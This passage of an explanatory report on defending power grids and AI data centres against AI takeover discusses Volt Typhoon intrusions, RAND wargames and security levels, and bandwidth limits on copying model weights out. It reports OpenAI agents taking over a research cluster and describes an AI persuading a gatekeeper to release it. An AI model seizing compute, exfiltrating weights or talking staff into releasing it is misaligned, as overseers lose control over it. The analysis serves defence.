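Manual control might work less well against a larger attack. One of the three companies lost 30 substations. If an AI disconnected 3,000 and the country had 100 crews that could each restore one an hour, the work would take at least 30 hours. Restoring a grid with more automation and fewer trained staff would take longer.

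### Volt Typhoon in American infrastructure

Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that US agencies link to the Chinese state, has concentrated on gaining and keeping access. In February 2024, CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, issued with the National Security Agency and the FBI, confirmed intrusions at communications, energy, transport and water organisations, some lasting at least five years. The agencies concluded that the hackers were preparing to disrupt services during a crisis or war with the United States. In one confirmed case, the hackers had reached a control system and were in a position to reach a second.

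The group usually enters through a flaw in a router, firewall or similar device connected to the internet. It then uses stolen accounts and software already on the network, which makes its activity look like ordinary administration. In one case, CISA found evidence of a buffer overflow in a firewall whose owner hadn't installed the patch. Memory-safe code might have prevented that break-in.

SecurityWeek's *China’s Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days* describes an intrusion at a small utility serving two towns in Massachusetts. The intrusion was discovered while the utility was installing a monitoring system from the security company Dragos, which later published the case to promote its products. According to CSIS's *Securing U.S. Critical Infrastructure against Evolving Cyber Threats*, the hackers wanted operating procedures and the layout of the grid, which would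 help them plan a physical attack.

Better code would have helped much more against Volt Typhoon than in Ukraine. The judgements in this table are inferences from the published accounts.

| Defence | Ukraine, 2015 | Volt Typhoon |
|---|---|---|
| Software without exploitable flaws | Little effect, since the attackers used deception and stolen passwords | Would close the group's usual way in |
| A second proof of identity at login | Would probably have blocked the remote logins | Would make stolen passwords less useful |
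| One-way links out of the control network | Would have blocked the remote commands | Would keep intruders in the office network away from controllers |
| Network monitoring | Might have revealed the preparations | Could shorten intrusions that now last for years |
| Manual operation | Restored power within hours | Would shorten an outage, but wouldn't remove the intruders |

### Protection in 2026

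US authorities are still finding intrusions of this kind. In August 2026 they disrupted a China-backed campaign against targets including power companies and the Department of Energy, according to court records described by Jones (2026) in *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure*. The campaign had lasted for years and used hijacked internet-connected devices.

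In October, Kapko (2026) reported in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* that Volt Typhoon had used a constantly changing set of hijacked devices to enter hundreds of critical infrastructure networks. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* that the group built this system after an earlier US crackdown and used it for three years. The human attackers substituted new machines for the ones they had lost and continued.

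Nobody knows how many intrusions remain. Dragos warned that investigators may never find some of them, according to The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities*. In *The Cyber Gap*, a September 2026 report for the Council on Foreign Relations, Ferren, Segal and Doshi conclude that the United States lacks the defences and the credible deterrent it needs against Chinese hacking.

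Even when officials find a weakness, they may struggle to get it fixed. According to Steve Newman's essay for the Center for AI Safety, CISA often has to issue subpoenas just to learn who owns a vulnerable system, and owners leave most of the problems it finds unfixed for the rest of the year.

Poland's electric grid was also hit by a cyberattack in December 2025, according to *Volt Typhoon*, a page of energy industry news from RTO Insider. The EU's NIS2 directive requires operators of essential services such as energy and water to manage cyber risks and report serious incidents. That gives regulators some power over careless operators, but operators would still have to replace old controllers.

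The research organisation RAND has tested how US officials might respond if AI were the attacker. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four exercises in which a total of 50 people, including current and former officials, advised the president during a fictional crisis. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried it out and have spread around the world.

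Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by then. They didn't know which equipment to disconnect first, or whether the government could organise a shutdown with the companies that owned it. They wanted secure communications, backup systems for infrastructure and a detailed plan in place before any such crisis. They favoured hardening infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised, whoever was behind the attack. The exercises can't show how likely such an attack is, because the scenario assumed the AI had already spread.

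### Whether an outage gives an AI power

An AI that can cause a blackout can't necessarily take control of a country. Even a great many cyberattacks by people using AI would probably not cause an existential catastrophe. Attackers would strike at different times, so defenders could learn from the early attacks. Technology companies worth trillions of dollars would also spend far more on security if their losses threatened their business. Such attacks could plausibly cost tens of billions of dollars a year without bringing society close to collapse.

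This reasoning is less reassuring about an attacker who secretly collects vulnerabilities and uses them all at once, because defenders would get no early attacks to learn from. A state could do this, but states usually avoid such attacks in peacetime. Newman warns the Center for AI Safety's readers not to mistake this restraint for security, and calls the unused capacity for harm a "cyberattack overhang". A misaligned AI might not fear retaliation as states do.

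An AI would still need electricity. Data centres have backup generators, but people have to deliver the fuel. Chips eventually fail, and the factories that make new ones depend on power, clean water, transport and thousands of skilled workers. An AI that destroyed these systems before it could run them itself would probably also destroy what it needs to keep running. An AI with robots that could maintain power stations and factories would have less reason for restraint, but by then it would already be very powerful.

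An AI might instead cut power to its opponents while keeping its own data centres running. This would require much more control than causing a general blackout, since the AI would have to keep selected power lines working while engineers tried to regain control of them. Staff who can operate substations by hand could both restore power to a city and cut power to a data centre.

RAND's 2025 study of extinction risk helps to separate damage from control. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, who led the study, writes that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction:

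- It would need to have extinction as an objective.
- It would have to control the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical factories.
- It would have to persuade people to help and hide its actions for long enough.
- It would have to keep operating without people.

Hardening infrastructure would mainly make it harder for an AI to control physical systems. It could also make it harder for the AI to hide, if operators monitored their networks well. Vermeer's team thought an AI lacking any of the four capabilities would fail, though they considered it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four. They concluded that killing everyone would be very hard by any of the methods they studied. Even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and they judged that a few thousand could eventually revive the species.

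*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, objects that an AI could take control without killing nearly so many people. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about 0.01% of the population. An AI that gained control this way could decide later what to do with the survivors.

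This is a good objection to treating extinction as the test for a takeover, but the Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded and could occupy the country. An AI with access only to the grid could demand obedience in exchange for electricity, but it would have no soldiers to enforce its demands. Its threat would also be much weaker if engineers could restore the power by hand within six hours. An outage is more useful to an AI that already has other ways to enforce its demands, such as officials who will follow its orders or an army of robots.

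### RAND's security levels for AI data centres

Many takeover scenarios depend on a much smaller set of sites, the data centres where the most capable AI runs. An AI that secretly controlled one of these data centres could gain power without causing an outage, as Shlegeris argued.

RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts about protecting a model's weights from theft and defined five levels of security. A data centre at level 1 can probably stop amateurs, and one at level 2 can stop most professional hackers who make a limited attempt. Level 3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders. Level 4 should withstand most routine operations by the hackers of leading states, and level 5 should withstand most of their top-priority operations. Dean used the top two levels in the security forecast for AI 2027.

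In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet protect a model connected to the internet against the most capable attackers. It thought the necessary measures might take about five years to develop and install.

Much of this work has little to do with flaws in code, because an attacker might instead bribe an engineer or plant a device inside the building. RAND wanted companies to adopt eight measures urgently. Only one, hardening the interfaces through which people and programs use a model, mainly concerns software vulnerabilities. The others include keeping fewer copies of the model's weights, giving fewer people access to them, watching for disloyal staff and hiring outsiders to stage realistic attacks.

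Companies could also limit how fast data can leave a data centre. Model weights are much larger than the text a model writes, so a link with only enough capacity for that text would take longer to copy the weights out. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and each user receives 200 characters a second, or about 200 bytes. Copying the weights would then take about 10 billion seconds divided by the number of users the link is built to serve.

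| Users at once | Speed of the link | Time to copy out 2 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 200 megabytes a second | about 3 hours |
| 10,000 | 2 megabytes a second | about 12 days |
| 100 | 20 kilobytes a second | about 3 years |

These times assume that the thief uses the whole link, which would leave no bandwidth for users and probably attract attention. A thief trying to stay hidden would need longer, though compressing the weights would reduce the time. The limit protects a model that only a small research team uses much better than it protects a popular commercial product.

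RAND's security levels concern theft of a model's weights, so a data centre could reach a high level and still let an AI running there use its computers for unauthorised work. *AI Security Priorities*, a 2026 research agenda by Gil Gekker and colleagues, addresses this danger. The experts consulted for it ranked research on AI attacks against the infrastructure that hosts the AI fifth for cost-effectiveness, but didn't include it among the ten most important priorities.

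The agenda suggests that the industry as a whole is behind, though it doesn't rate individual companies. Gekker and colleagues write that AI companies, governments and other organisations have yet to adopt systematic security practices, and that no company can deal with threats from states on its own. Confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect weights even while the model is running, was one of RAND's urgent measures in 2024. Two years later it was still fourth on the list of important work to do. Some of the agenda's authors disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security services and could profit from the recommendations.

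OpenAI's agents took over one of the company's research clusters in July 2026, which supports the same conclusion. The agents started inside the company's systems, and OpenAI may protect its model weights better than it protected that cluster. But a company aiming for the highest levels of security would first have to remove weaknesses as simple as leftover keys.

### Whether to harden data centres first

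The best argument for starting with data centres is that there are few of them and their owners are rich, whereas there are thousands of utilities. Companies are still building data centres, so they can include data diodes and secure hardware from the start. Better protection against theft could also ease the pressure of international competition, as it might have done in the AI 2027 scenario.

Protecting a few sites achieves less if similar models run elsewhere. If one company isolates its best model and a competitor six months behind doesn't, the competitor's model may pose the same danger six months later. Isolation is also expensive for a company whose customers expect its models to answer them online and use the web.

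Staff would still have to communicate with an isolated AI, and it might persuade one of them to help it. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* describes an experiment in which Yudkowsky played a confined superintelligence and often talked a gatekeeper into releasing it. A few role-playing games are weak evidence about real employees with colleagues watching them, but they show why a company shouldn't let one person alone approve an AI's release.

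Security could also protect a misaligned AI from people. A data centre with guards, its own power station and few authorised staff would be hard for thieves to enter, but also hard for a government to inspect or shut down.

Companies could reduce these problems by securing their most capable internal models first. These models don't have to serve millions of customers, so a slow link and an isolated network would hinder them less, and they often run with fewer safeguards than commercial products. Utilities could act at the same time, because adding two-factor authentication and training crews to operate equipment manually takes different people and much less money. At both kinds of site, people need a way to cut the power that doesn't depend on software, and at a data centre some of those people should work for someone other than the AI company.
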